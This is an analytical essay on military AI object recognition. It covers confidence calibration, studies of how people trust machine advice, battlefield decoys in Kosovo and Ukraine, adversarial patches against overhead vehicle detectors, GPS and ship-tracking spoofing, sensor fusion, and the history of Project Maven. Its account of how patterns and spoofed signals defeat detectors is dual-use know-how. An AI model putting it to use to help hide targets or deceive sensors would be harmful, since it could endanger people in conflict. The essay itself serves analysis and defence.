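Developers can fill some of the gaps with synthetic training images that show the target in conditions they have never been able to photograph. But the 2025 review of radar recognition lists the difference between simulated and real images as a separate source of domain shift. A model trained on synthetic overhead views might still fail on real ones, and its developers need at least some real examples to find out.

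Another remedy, domain adaptation, combines labelled images from the old conditions with unlabelled images from the new ones. In one version, the model labels the new images and then trains on a selection of those labels. *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (2025) warns that those labels depend on what the model learned in the old domain, so errors can accumulate. If developers had selected the most confident labels from Simpson's program, they might have filled the new training set with mistakes.

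An enemy can also deliberately make sensor data differ from the data an AI was trained on. Defense One presented Simpson's test as a reminder of how vulnerable AI is to spoofed data.

### Calibrated confidence scores

A model's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often it is right. About nine in ten of the outputs that a calibrated model scores at 0.9 are correct.

Many classifiers are overconfident on unfamiliar images because of how they calculate their scores. The last step of a typical classifier gives each category it knows a score, and these scores must add up to 1 even when the image shows none of those categories. Training also rewards the model for giving nearly all of that total to the labelled category, so a chance resemblance can produce a high score. The score compares the known categories with one another and does not measure how closely the image resembles the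 training data.

The usual summary of how far a model's scores are from its results is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the model's outputs into bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. In each bin they find the gap between the share of outputs that were right and the average confidence. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

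Here n_b is the number of outputs in bin b, N is the total number of outputs, acc_b is the share of the bin's outputs that were right, and conf_b is their average confidence. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs. It gives 60 of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets 54 right, so that bin has no gap between confidence and accuracy. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.7 and gets 20 right, a gap of 0.2. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08.

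The public figures for Simpson's program are only enough to calculate the ECE with a single bin that holds every output. Its weight is 1, so the ECE is |0.25 − 0.90|, or 0.65. If 0.90 was the average score, sorting the outputs into more bins could raise this figure but not lower it. An analyst who took the scores at face value would have expected 10 errors in every 100 outputs and found 75. Discarding low-scoring outputs would have helped little if most outputs had scores near 90 per cent.

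A model can have a low ECE and still perform poorly. If the program had scored every output at 0.25, its ECE in the overhead test would have been zero, but it would have recognised no more missiles. Analysts would at least have known from the low scores to check every output.

Calibration also holds only under particular conditions. Developers can correct overconfidence by rescaling scores to match results on labelled images, but a correction based on oblique views is valid only for those views. The scores from Simpson's program may have been well calibrated in its first test, in which case the ECE from that test would not have predicted the overconfidence in the second.

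### Flagging unfamiliar images

Developers can instead train a model to give low scores to images outside the categories it knows. *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, by Meyers, Murry and colleagues, describes doing this by showing classifiers outliers during training and changing the training objective. This qualifies Simpson's verdict that the algorithm was not at fault. The wrong training data can explain the low accuracy, but a different training method might have produced lower confidence.

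Other methods add a separate check for unfamiliar input. *GEPC* (2026) uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and checks whether the model processes an image consistently when it is flipped or otherwise transformed. The researchers tested the method on radar images of the sea, counting patches of empty water as familiar and patches containing a ship as unfamiliar. They did not retrain the underlying model on radar data, and they took some of the ships from a second dataset.

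A method of this kind could help a military that has few labelled radar images. However, a ship on empty water is novel in a different way from a known missile seen from a new angle, where only the appearance has changed. If the recogniser can still identify the missile, a warning wastes the analyst's time, but if it can't, the lack of a warning leaves the analyst with a wrong identification reported with high confidence. Developers have to consider both problems when they set the threshold for warnings.

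### How people respond to machine confidence

Better scores help only if people use them. Meyers and colleagues, most of them at the Air Force Research Laboratory or the contractor DCS Corporation, studied this with 130 people recruited online. They presented the results at the 2025 Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences.

Each participant supervised a program that sorted pictures of cats and dogs. In each of ten rounds, the participant had 15 seconds to review 15 pictures and correct any wrong labels. About three labels in each round were wrong. Participants began with a $10 bonus and lost 25 cents for every picture that ended up in the wrong category. A green border meant the program's confidence was at least 80 per cent, and a yellow border meant it was lower. The researchers randomly gave each person either a calibrated classifier or an uncalibrated one, which showed high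 confidence whether it was right or wrong.

Afterwards, participants described the program and their strategy, and the researchers counted the themes. People with the calibrated classifier said more than four times as often that it was accurate when confident. They expressed trust at least three times as often and distrust about half as often. They also wrote more about using the colours and less about checking every picture by hand. One described losing bonus money until they decided to focus on the yellow borders.

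These are counts of comments, without tests of statistical significance, and one answer could count towards several themes. But Meyers and colleagues cite related experiments by the same research group in which people using calibrated classifiers performed better and decided faster.

Participants learned to skip the green pictures, which made sense as long as green meant "probably right" but could also be dangerous after a domain shift. Simpson's program would have put green borders around most of its errors, and an analyst used to a calibrated display would have skipped them. The experiment did not test this, because every picture showed a cat or a dog and no participant switched from one classifier to the other.

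In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues measured how misleading confidence affects people's answers. They gave 184 participants 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, given with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for ten puzzles. In the calibrated cases, right advice came with high confidence or wrong advice with low confidence. In the miscalibrated cases, the researchers reversed the pairing.

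Calibrated advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 18 to 23), and miscalibrated advice raised it by 2 points (0 to 4). When the confidence was misleading, participants were more likely to abandon a right answer for wrong advice, and more likely to reject right advice when they had started with a wrong answer. The ratio of abandoning a right answer to keeping it rose from 0.14 to 0.46, and the ratio of rejecting right advice to accepting it rose from 0.54 to 6.29.

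The experiment exaggerates the contrast a working analyst would see, because few real systems so consistently give high scores to wrong answers and low scores to correct ones. The two conditions also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. Still, the result suggests that unreliable scores lead people to reject correct answers with low scores, as well as encouraging misplaced trust.

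*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and found that when people reported less trust in AI systems, their reliance on them did not always fall by as much. However, only one of the six studies deliberately introduced AI errors, and none formally measured whether people's reliance tracked the system's performance over time.

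### Advice about aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to military recognition in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples represented all adults except in China and Russia, where they represented only urban adults.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised on five pictures with feedback and no time limit. In ten further rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds and the aircraft was partly hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation and could change their answer, but in the control condition they received none and their first answer stood.

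The recommendation came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or as still going through it, and they randomly varied whether the advice was right. They call the two descriptions high and low confidence, but both describe the adviser's preparation. Participants never saw a confidence score for an individual picture, so the experiment cannot show how they would have responded to Simpson's 90 per cent.

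Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds that allowed it. They switched more often when the adviser had finished testing. They followed the human most when advisers were well tested, but followed the AI more than the human when advisers were still in testing. The description of the AI's testing made little difference to people with below-average general trust in AI.

Experience with AI had a nonlinear effect. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. The table gives the estimated chance that a person would switch after advice from an AI, with other characteristics held at their averages.

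| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People with almost no background tend towards algorithm aversion, rejecting an algorithm's advice despite evidence in its favour. Those with a little background are the most prone to automation bias, and those with the most background rely on the AI more appropriately.

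The switching rates alone do not show this, because switching after correct advice is a good decision. The results for participants who had done badly during practice are better evidence. When these participants switched to follow the algorithm, they were right about half the time if they had little background in AI and nearly 70 per cent of the time if they had a lot. There is least evidence about people who know the most about AI, since only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

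These results apply only partly to trained imagery analysts. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing between two options, so they had good reason to take advice. A trained analyst has more to lose by abandoning a first judgment. Participants who did well in practice switched less often after AI advice. Those with perfect practice scores changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got every practice picture wrong.

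### Experiments with officers and cadets

A later experiment casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's argument that the public should perform this task much as military personnel would. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

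In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. For rounds where the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the young people in the public sample barely distinguished between the two.

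Cadets and the public had similar rates of algorithm aversion, at 44.4 and 45.1 per cent, but these figures are probably too high. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, with an AI adviser in 44 per cent of rounds, which gives about 520 rounds with AI advice of any kind. The published total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and a cadet who was already right had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

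The cadets' advantage may come from their training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the experiment cannot prove it, because the two groups differed in other ways. The public had taken the survey three years earlier, in nine countries, and the cadets were much better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent of practice answers correct against 52 per cent for the public. The experiment also did not test errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alert, although an analyst who relies on a detector to search imagery is exposed to them.

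Israeli personnel were more clearly reluctant to follow a machine. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 military personnel. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

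Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias but stresses that the finding comes from a single study with clear limits. A lower approval rate also does not show that people can tell good recommendations from bad ones, and more detail could make them accept both.

Participants in a study may also be more careful than operators under pressure. A reader of Schneier's blog contrasted the finding with reports from Gaza, also mentioned in the paper, that operators approved targets from the Israeli system Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on Lavender was probably wrong and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. If they are right, an individual's caution matters less than the confidence threshold a commander sets, and the reliability of that threshold depends on how well the system's scores are calibrated.

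*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 Australian experiment in which 81 trainee officers watched 12 short videos as if through the camera of a remote weapon. In each video, a person approached friendly troops, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. Some videos had labels like those of an object detector, either right or wrong, and others had none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often the trainees decided correctly.

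The trainees could see the person, and the researchers had warned them that the labels might be wrong. Dobos and colleagues think either fact could explain the result. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. An analyst with a clear image might ignore a bad label in the same way, but one looking at a radar return or a fused track has much less direct evidence for checking the label.

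Few of these experiments involve intelligence work. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 30 participants 50 media articles and gave a random subset of the participants an AI tool for searching and summarising. Those with the tool made better assessments under time pressure but were no more confident in their sources. The material was text, so the experiment does not settle how analysts would treat a score on an image.

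Researchers still know little about how analysts interpret a machine's stated uncertainty. *Yes, No, Maybe So* (Dreslin and Baweja, 2025) proposes a study that would show participants several outputs from large general-purpose AI models and ask how they interpret the uncertainty information. A test closer to Simpson's would give working analysts a detector with reliable scores, change the viewing angle without telling them, and record how many errors they accepted before they stopped relying on it.

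## Decoys, jamming and spoofed data

Simpson's program failed on an unfamiliar view without any attempt at deception. In war, an enemy can make sensor data misleading before any software runs. Camouflage hides an object or changes its appearance, and a decoy is a false target for the sensor to detect. Jamming obscures a signal with noise, while spoofing imitates the signal so that a receiver accepts false information as genuine.

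Jamming is usually easier to notice than deception, because the operator sees static or loses a position fix. When deception succeeds, the sensor works normally and the picture may be sharp. A detector that reports a wooden tank as a tank has correctly found the shape it was trained to recognize, and its high confidence score reflects only the resemblance.

### The Kosovo tank count

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, during Serbia's campaign of ethnic cleansing in Kosovo. Serbian troops hid their armour and put out decoys. The Independent described fake tanks built from black logs on old lorry wheels, and a false bridge of plastic sheeting, 300 metres from a real one, that NATO "destroyed" many times.

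In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) describes flying 28 missions over Kosovo in an A-10 attack aircraft. Haun stayed above 10,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire and searched for targets by eye and with commercial binoculars. Decoys were hard to tell from real vehicles at that height, and pilots often did not try. They bombed what they found, and if the target disappeared, it had probably been a decoy. Haun defends this practice because bombs were plentiful and targets rare, so wasting a bomb was better than letting a tank get away. The same reasoning would not suit a force with few guided weapons.

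The number of tanks destroyed became a public dispute. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) compares four sets of figures.

| Origin of the figures | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| US defence leaders, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
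| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

NATO's analysts started from 1,955 missions in which pilots claimed hits, according to the Associated Press (1999). They accepted a claim only if a second source, such as cockpit video or a satellite image, supported it. About half of the claims failed. According to The Independent, investigators accepted 93 of the 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, 26 because they found wrecks on the ground and 67 on other evidence. They classed 19 reports as duplicates and nine as strikes on decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60.

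Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. A British minister's answer in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, lists the 26 wrecks as 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* traces Newsweek's information to a working draft with data from July 1999, when a team was surveying the ground. Newsweek's 14 may therefore be the number of tanks the team found, while NATO's 93 includes damaged vehicles the Serbs could have taken away. They had about ten days to withdraw and brought in about a hundred heavy transporters.

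Rebecca Grant, who wrote *True Blue* and had advised the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, considers NATO's count reasonable and perhaps conservative. A critic replied in a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine that analysts had reclassified 16 strikes late in the analysis, from repeated hits to separate kills. The critic also quoted the survey team's view that some of the reported armour was probably other vehicles, including civilian ones.

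Known decoys explain little of the gap between the counts. They account for nine of the 181 reported strikes on tanks and guns, and for 25 of the 1,102 strikes of all kinds that NATO validated. These are minimum figures, since the unconfirmed strikes may include more decoys.

People made these identifications without an automated detector, but developers need such records to train and test one. Three months of work with imagery, video and a ground survey did not settle whether NATO had hit 13 armoured vehicles or 93. A developer who used the pilots' reports as labels would have trained a model to classify some decoy tanks made of logs as real.

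### Decoys and painted trucks in Ukraine

Both sides in Ukraine use decoy tanks, from canvas on wooden frames to inflatable models that imitate a tank's heat and radar signature, according to Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025).

Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability*, by two US Army air defence officers, describes a Russian attack on what looked like a Patriot, the American system that Ukraine uses against ballistic missiles. After a satellite picked up electronic signals, Russia sent a drone to investigate. Analysts identified a launcher, a generator and a radar in its video, and attack drones destroyed the radar. The next day a Patriot in the same area intercepted a missile. Russian military bloggers then reviewed the footage and noticed interceptors apparently made of wood, the wrong kind of generator, and a crew member calmly driving a tow truck to the wreck.

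An imperfect decoy could work because jamming and air defences had pushed both armies towards cheap drones with low-resolution video, in which painted wood and scrap metal can pass for a Patriot. Jamming can therefore make deception easier even when some of the video gets through. Ukrainian crews also move the fake equipment and tend to it after a strike to make it look like part of a working unit.

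By May 2025, Russian officials had claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems, and they claimed as many as five more later that year. Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still using Patriots. The two sides may count a "system" differently, but the claims are consistent with many of the strikes having hit decoys. *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (SOFX, 2026) reports that a Russian drone hit a full-size model of an F-16 at a Ukrainian airfield in January 2026, and that the Russian unit confirmed the target was a decoy.

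Russia also flies decoys. Associated Press' *Operation False Target* describes a factory that makes hundreds of decoy drones to overwhelm Ukraine's defences. The decoys look the same on radar as armed drones, and some carry rags or foam. According to Ukrinform's *AP*, two Associated Press sources said that unarmed decoys made up more than half of the drones sent against Ukraine. If they are right, a radar classifier that labelled every drone as armed would be wrong more than half the time. The defenders might still prefer those errors to letting an armed drone through.

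These decoys mostly deceived people. The clearest recent attempt to deceive automated recognition emerged in late May 2026, in photographs of Russian trucks covered in white stripes or swirling leaf shapes. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, compares the trucks with Russian bombers that had carried old tyres on their wings since 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that many computer vision models had difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings.

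Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that painting stripes on a truck makes it look unlike the images a classifier was trained on. This is domain shift caused deliberately by an enemy. Humphreys said developers could retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped trucks, but the Russians could then change the pattern.

Branka Marijan, a researcher quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), warned that retraining a model too heavily on one pattern might lead it to flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. Newdick points out that the paint could also make the trucks easier to find, because developers could train a drone to look for stripes that nothing else on the battlefield has.

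There is no good public evidence that the paint works. A Ukrainian officer quoted by UNITED24 Media said it would not prevent strikes, but Ukrainian officers have a reason to say so. Marijan notes that it offers very little protection if a drone relies mainly on thermal imaging. The photographs prove only that some Russian units think the paint is worth trying. A proper test would compare how often the same detector recognises painted and unpainted trucks in similar conditions.

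*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes such a test for other camouflage. The test covers seven types of military vehicle under foliage, netting or multispectral camouflage, and compares the results with those for 190 images of the same types uncovered. Most of the images of camouflaged vehicles are close-ups from the ground, so a detector can usually find the vehicle. Identifying the type is harder because six of the seven have a similar barrel, turret, hull and tracks. An analyst could therefore receive an image in which a tank is correctly located but labelled as the wrong type.

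### Patterns designed against a detector

The truck paint looks improvised, but researchers with access to a detector can use a computer to search for a pattern that the detector handles badly. A detector scores how likely each region of an image is to contain an object, based on the colours, edges and textures that accompanied such objects in training. A pattern that disrupts these cues, called an adversarial patch, can lower the score while leaving the object in plain view. Other patches make a detector report objects that are not there.

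Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, first added patterns to existing overhead images of cars. A designed pattern on the roof lowered the detector's mean average precision, a summary of how well it finds and locates objects, from 56 per cent to 6 per cent. A random pattern lowered it to 20 per cent, so much of the fall came from covering the roof. The designed pattern had a clearer advantage in lowering the detector's scores, cutting them by 73 per cent on average, against 29 per cent for the random one.

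The outdoor tests used printed patterns on or around three cars, filmed from heights of about 40 and 60 metres. The patterns reduced the detector's average score to between 0.197 and 0.746 of its normal value. Whether a car escapes detection depends on the system's reporting threshold. If the car normally scores 0.9 and the system reports anything above 0.5, the weakest result lowers the score to 0.67 and the system still reports the car, while the strongest lowers it to 0.18 and the car does not appear on the analyst's list.

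Patterns on the ground around the car lowered scores most in the digital images, but patterns on the roof usually lowered them more outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that small placement errors and changes of viewpoint spoil a pattern on the ground, whereas one on the roof moves with the car.

Woo and Lee's outdoor figures may not be new evidence, because their table cites an earlier test by Du, Chen and colleagues, published in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that scores fell by 25 to 85 per cent in the earlier test, close to the 25 to 80 per cent calculated from Woo and Lee's ratios. It would be unwise to count Woo and Lee's paper and the 2021 paper as independent confirmations. Du and colleagues concluded that the threat was realistic but its strength depended on lighting,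 weather, season and distance.

A test led by RAND had the opposite result. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, filmed a Jeep in the California desert from a drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres). They tested four versions of a detector. For the version trained on drone images of a military vehicle, the larger digital pattern lowered mean average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, while a random pattern had no effect. But when the researchers printed their patterns and took them to the desert, they found no video frame in which one worked as intended.

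Hartnett and colleagues think scale was the likely cause. In one digital example, shrinking the pattern to 89.5 per cent of its original size cancelled its effect. One pattern designed on satellite images would have been 48 metres wide at their scale, but the largest printed sheet was 1.2 metres wide. The researchers conclude that the real-world threat may be overstated, but acknowledge that they had limited resources and did not test the best available detectors.

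The two outdoor results are compatible because a pattern can work against a known detector at a known distance and fail when the distance changes. An enemy would seldom know exactly which model is being used, or from what height, so a wooden decoy or a net is more dependable.

Woo and Lee cite a defence that finds suspicious patches in an image and removes them. They also cite a later comparison of defences, which found that accuracy in locating patches may be a poor guide to how well the detector works afterwards. They suggest checking whether a car vanishes and reappears between video frames as well. *ARMOR* (2026) presents a defence for overhead car detection and tests it more strictly, against an attacker who knows the defence and designs the pattern to defeat it. This is the appropriate standard for war, since an enemy may capture the equipment. The Air Force has asked the National Academies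 to examine how well it can test AI against realistic threats.

### False positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals. A jammer drowns out these signals, while a spoofer makes the receiver report the wrong position by sending imitations with false timing.

Spoofed position data can give a correctly detected target the wrong coordinates. Suppose software detects a real launcher in an image from a drone. It calculates the launcher's coordinates from the camera's direction and the drone's own position. If a spoofer has shifted that position by two kilometres, the launcher's coordinates will be wrong by about the same distance, but the image and the confidence score will look the same. An analyst may notice the error if the drone also measures its own movement with inertial sensors, or if the software compares the ground below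 with a stored map.

Ship tracking has a similar weakness. Large ships use the Automatic Identification System to broadcast their identity, position and course, mainly to avoid collisions. The basic system does not verify these messages, so a ship can broadcast a false position, and others can create a false track for it.

In June 2021, tracking data showed the British destroyer HMS *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen* leaving Odesa at night and approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. Live webcams showed both ships still in port, as the naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News. Software that raised an alert would have correctly interpreted false data. The webcams exposed the deception because they did not depend on the tracking data. Far out at sea there would be no webcam, and the next satellite image might be hours away.

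### What a second sensor adds

The webcam is an example of how fusion can defeat deception. An enemy who wants to fool two different sensors has to fake two different physical signs. Striped paint may confuse a camera, but a thermal sensor can still detect the engine's heat. An unheated wooden tank may look real in daylight but wrong in a thermal image.

The value of a second report can be calculated from odds. Suppose that a launcher is present in one location in 100, so the odds before any report are 1 to 99. Each of two sensors reports a launcher 20 times as often when one is present as when none is. A report from one sensor multiplies the odds by 20, and reports from two independent sensors multiply them by 400:

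(1 / 99) × 20 × 20 = 400 / 99

Odds of 400 to 99 equal a probability of about 80 per cent. But the second multiplication is valid only if the sensors err independently. If one decoy fools both, the second sensor will report a launcher whether the object is real or fake, so its report adds no information. The odds then stay at 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 per cent, but a fusion system that assumes independence would still display 80 per cent.

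Most real cases fall between these two figures. Suppose each sensor reports 80 per cent of launchers and 4 per cent of locations without one, which gives the same factor of 20. Among 10,000 locations with 100 launchers, both sensors will report 64 of the launchers and about 16 other locations, so 80 per cent of the joint reports are right. If the enemy places 99 decoys that always fool both sensors, while each sensor's overall false alarm rate stays at 4 per cent, both will report the same 64 launchers, all 99 decoys and about nine other locations. The share of joint reports that are right then falls to 37 per cent.

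Separate tests of the two sensors would not reveal this change, because each sensor's detection rate and false alarm rate stay the same. Testers have to measure how often both sensors are wrong together, using the kinds of decoy the enemy uses. The inflatable tanks that imitate both heat and radar signatures undermine the assumption that the sensors' errors are independent.

Sensors can also share an error without a decoy. A camera and a radar on one drone may give the same false location because both use the same navigation receiver. In the Patriot case, the drone's crew knew where to look from the satellite's report, which may also have influenced what the analysts expected.

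Several accurate signs can point to the same wrong conclusion. In May 1999, Haun saw muddy vehicle tracks leading from military earthworks to a large barn in Kosovo. Intelligence had reported Serbian tanks in the village, and drone surveillance had shown Serbian vehicles entering a similar building elsewhere. Haun and two Turkish aircraft bombed the barn. It gave off the same yellowish-green smoke that other pilots had reported from the other building.

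Haun believed for more than a decade that the strike had destroyed armour. When he visited the farm in 2010, the family said that the Serbs had kept tanks in the barn but had left the day before the attack. The bombs had killed 60 sheep and destroyed a tractor and a car, and the owners had fled from the attached house. The tracks, earthworks and reports that led to the strike were accurate, but they all came from the Serbs' earlier presence. They were strong evidence that tanks had been at the farm, but much weaker evidence that any remained.

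### Discounting a source with a poor record

A fusion system can give less weight to sources that have often been wrong. One method uses subjective logic, which describes an opinion by its belief, disbelief and uncertainty, three numbers that add up to 1. *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment* (Cerutti, Toniolo and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the method with a military analyst who uses two unreliable sensors to find out whether an area contains a certain weapon.

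The analyst's opinion of a sensor comes from its record. After r correct answers and w wrong ones:

b = r / (r + w + 2), d = w / (r + w + 2), u = 2 / (r + w + 2)

A sensor that was right 16 times and wrong twice gets a belief of 0.8, with 0.1 each for disbelief and uncertainty. If it now reports with complete certainty that the weapon is present, the analyst's belief that the weapon is present should be 0.8. If the sensor's report is inconclusive, the analyst should remain uncertain, however good the sensor's record is.

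Suppose a second sensor was right 12 times and wrong six times, which gives a belief of 0.6, and it also reports the weapon with certainty. Cerutti and colleagues average the discounted opinions, giving each sensor a weight of b + u/2. The weights here are 0.85 and 0.65, and the combined belief is:

(0.85 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.6) / (0.85 + 0.65) ≈ 0.71

The average is lower than the 0.8 from the better sensor alone, even though the two sensors agree. Multiplying the odds would have raised the probability. Averaging avoids counting the same evidence twice, which is useful if one decoy may have fooled both sensors. But if the sensors are independent, averaging wastes the support that one gives the other.

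Cerutti and colleagues tested their rules on simulated networks of 50 agents, each with a fixed chance of answering truthfully. One agent had to judge strangers from the opinions of agents it knew. The best new rule estimated the probability of a truthful answer with a median error of 0.141, against 0.144 for the standard method. On a measure that also accounts for uncertainty, it reduced the median error from 0.585 to 0.415. They report improvements of 5 and 56 per cent, but these figures come from a statistical test that ranks the differences and are not the percentages by which errors fell.

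The simulated agents gave false answers at random, regardless of the stakes, but an enemy can leave a source alone for years and corrupt it only on the day of an attack. A ship-tracking feed that was right about 998 routine voyages and never wrong would get a belief of 0.998. That record is strong evidence that equipment faults are rare, but very weak evidence that the feed won't show a false track on the night of an attack. An enemy could also feed a good sensor harmless falsehoods until the system discounts its reports, and then move real forces past it.

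A source's record is also only as reliable as the checks on which of its past reports were right, and in Kosovo the two sides never agreed on which were. If Russian analysts recorded a destroyed Patriot decoy as a success, the system would rate the source more highly because of a mistaken report. Ukrainian crews encourage this mistake by tending to decoys after a strike.

### Human analysts are fooled too

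Supporters of automation can fairly reply that most of these deceptions worked on people. Pilots bombed decoy tanks made of logs, and trained analysts mistook a wooden Patriot for a real one. Artists painted the first dazzle patterns on British warships in 1917 to confuse submarine officers looking through periscopes. Before their lesson, the intelligence analysts tested by Kamali and colleagues misjudged more than a quarter of the images they saw.

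People and machines do not make all the same mistakes, however. Humphreys told RFE/RL that a human can easily recognize a Russian truck despite its stripes. A person can also use signs that a vehicle detector would not normally be trained to detect, such as the tow truck driver's lack of hurry. But the bloggers who noticed this had time to study the footage after the strike, and the analysts choosing the target may not have.

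A machine can examine far more images than an analyst, including thermal ones, and does not get tired. But drones running the same model are all likely to make the same mistake about the same pattern, whereas two analysts may disagree about an odd shape. A fair comparison would test analysts and a current detector on the same mixture of real and fake targets, at the same resolution and with the same time limit. None of these cases includes such a test, so they cannot show whether analysts or detectors are harder to deceive overall.

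Deception can also make people too distrustful. Forces News reports that drones have made decoys easier to spot, yet in many ways more effective, because decoys create doubt. A commander who has wasted missiles on inflatable launchers may hesitate to fire at a real one, and an analyst may reject a detector's correct reports after it has made a few embarrassing mistakes.

Having a person check the machine's reports helps most when the person and the machine have different weaknesses. An operator who sees a striped truck will probably recognise it, but a drone that searches on its own may never show it to the operator. Newdick thinks the paint is probably meant for this search phase. A good decoy does trigger an alert, and the analyst then examines the same low-resolution video. If nothing in the video reveals the decoy, the analyst's agreement, like the second sensor's report in the calculation,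 leaves the probability at 17 per cent.

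## The Maven Smart System from exercises to war

American forces now do much of this checking in the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built to combine intelligence feeds, mark possible targets and send them to commanders for approval. It grew out of a much smaller project to recognise objects in drone video. Soldiers' opinions of it have changed a good deal since then. Some who at first dismissed the software later learned when to switch it off. At least one came to accept its suggestions with little idea of the reasons for them.

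### From drone video to a shared platform

Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, started Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone footage. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel and intelligence officer, ran it from day to day. Much of what is publicly known about its history comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who interviewed Cukor every week for a year and published the book *Project Maven* in 2026. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cukor wanted to bypass the separation between intelligence and operations and deliver AI output directly to the people who carry out strikes. She concludes that targeting was always the intention, although officials said at the time that the project had nothing to do with it.

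Google was the first main technology partner and worked on the detection algorithms and a map-like display. It withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Cukor then persuaded Palantir to build the display, which became the Maven Smart System, while other companies supplied algorithms. The name Maven therefore refers to both the software that detects objects and the platform where people see the detections alongside other intelligence.

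People can trust the Maven Smart System without trusting its detectors. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that in 2021–22 the project cut its algorithms from more than 1,500 to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Manson told Hendrix that the technology still wasn't good enough in the Ukraine war, but that its supporters could argue inside the Pentagon that the system was very helpful. A commander may well value having every feed on one map while doubting the boxes a detector draws on it.

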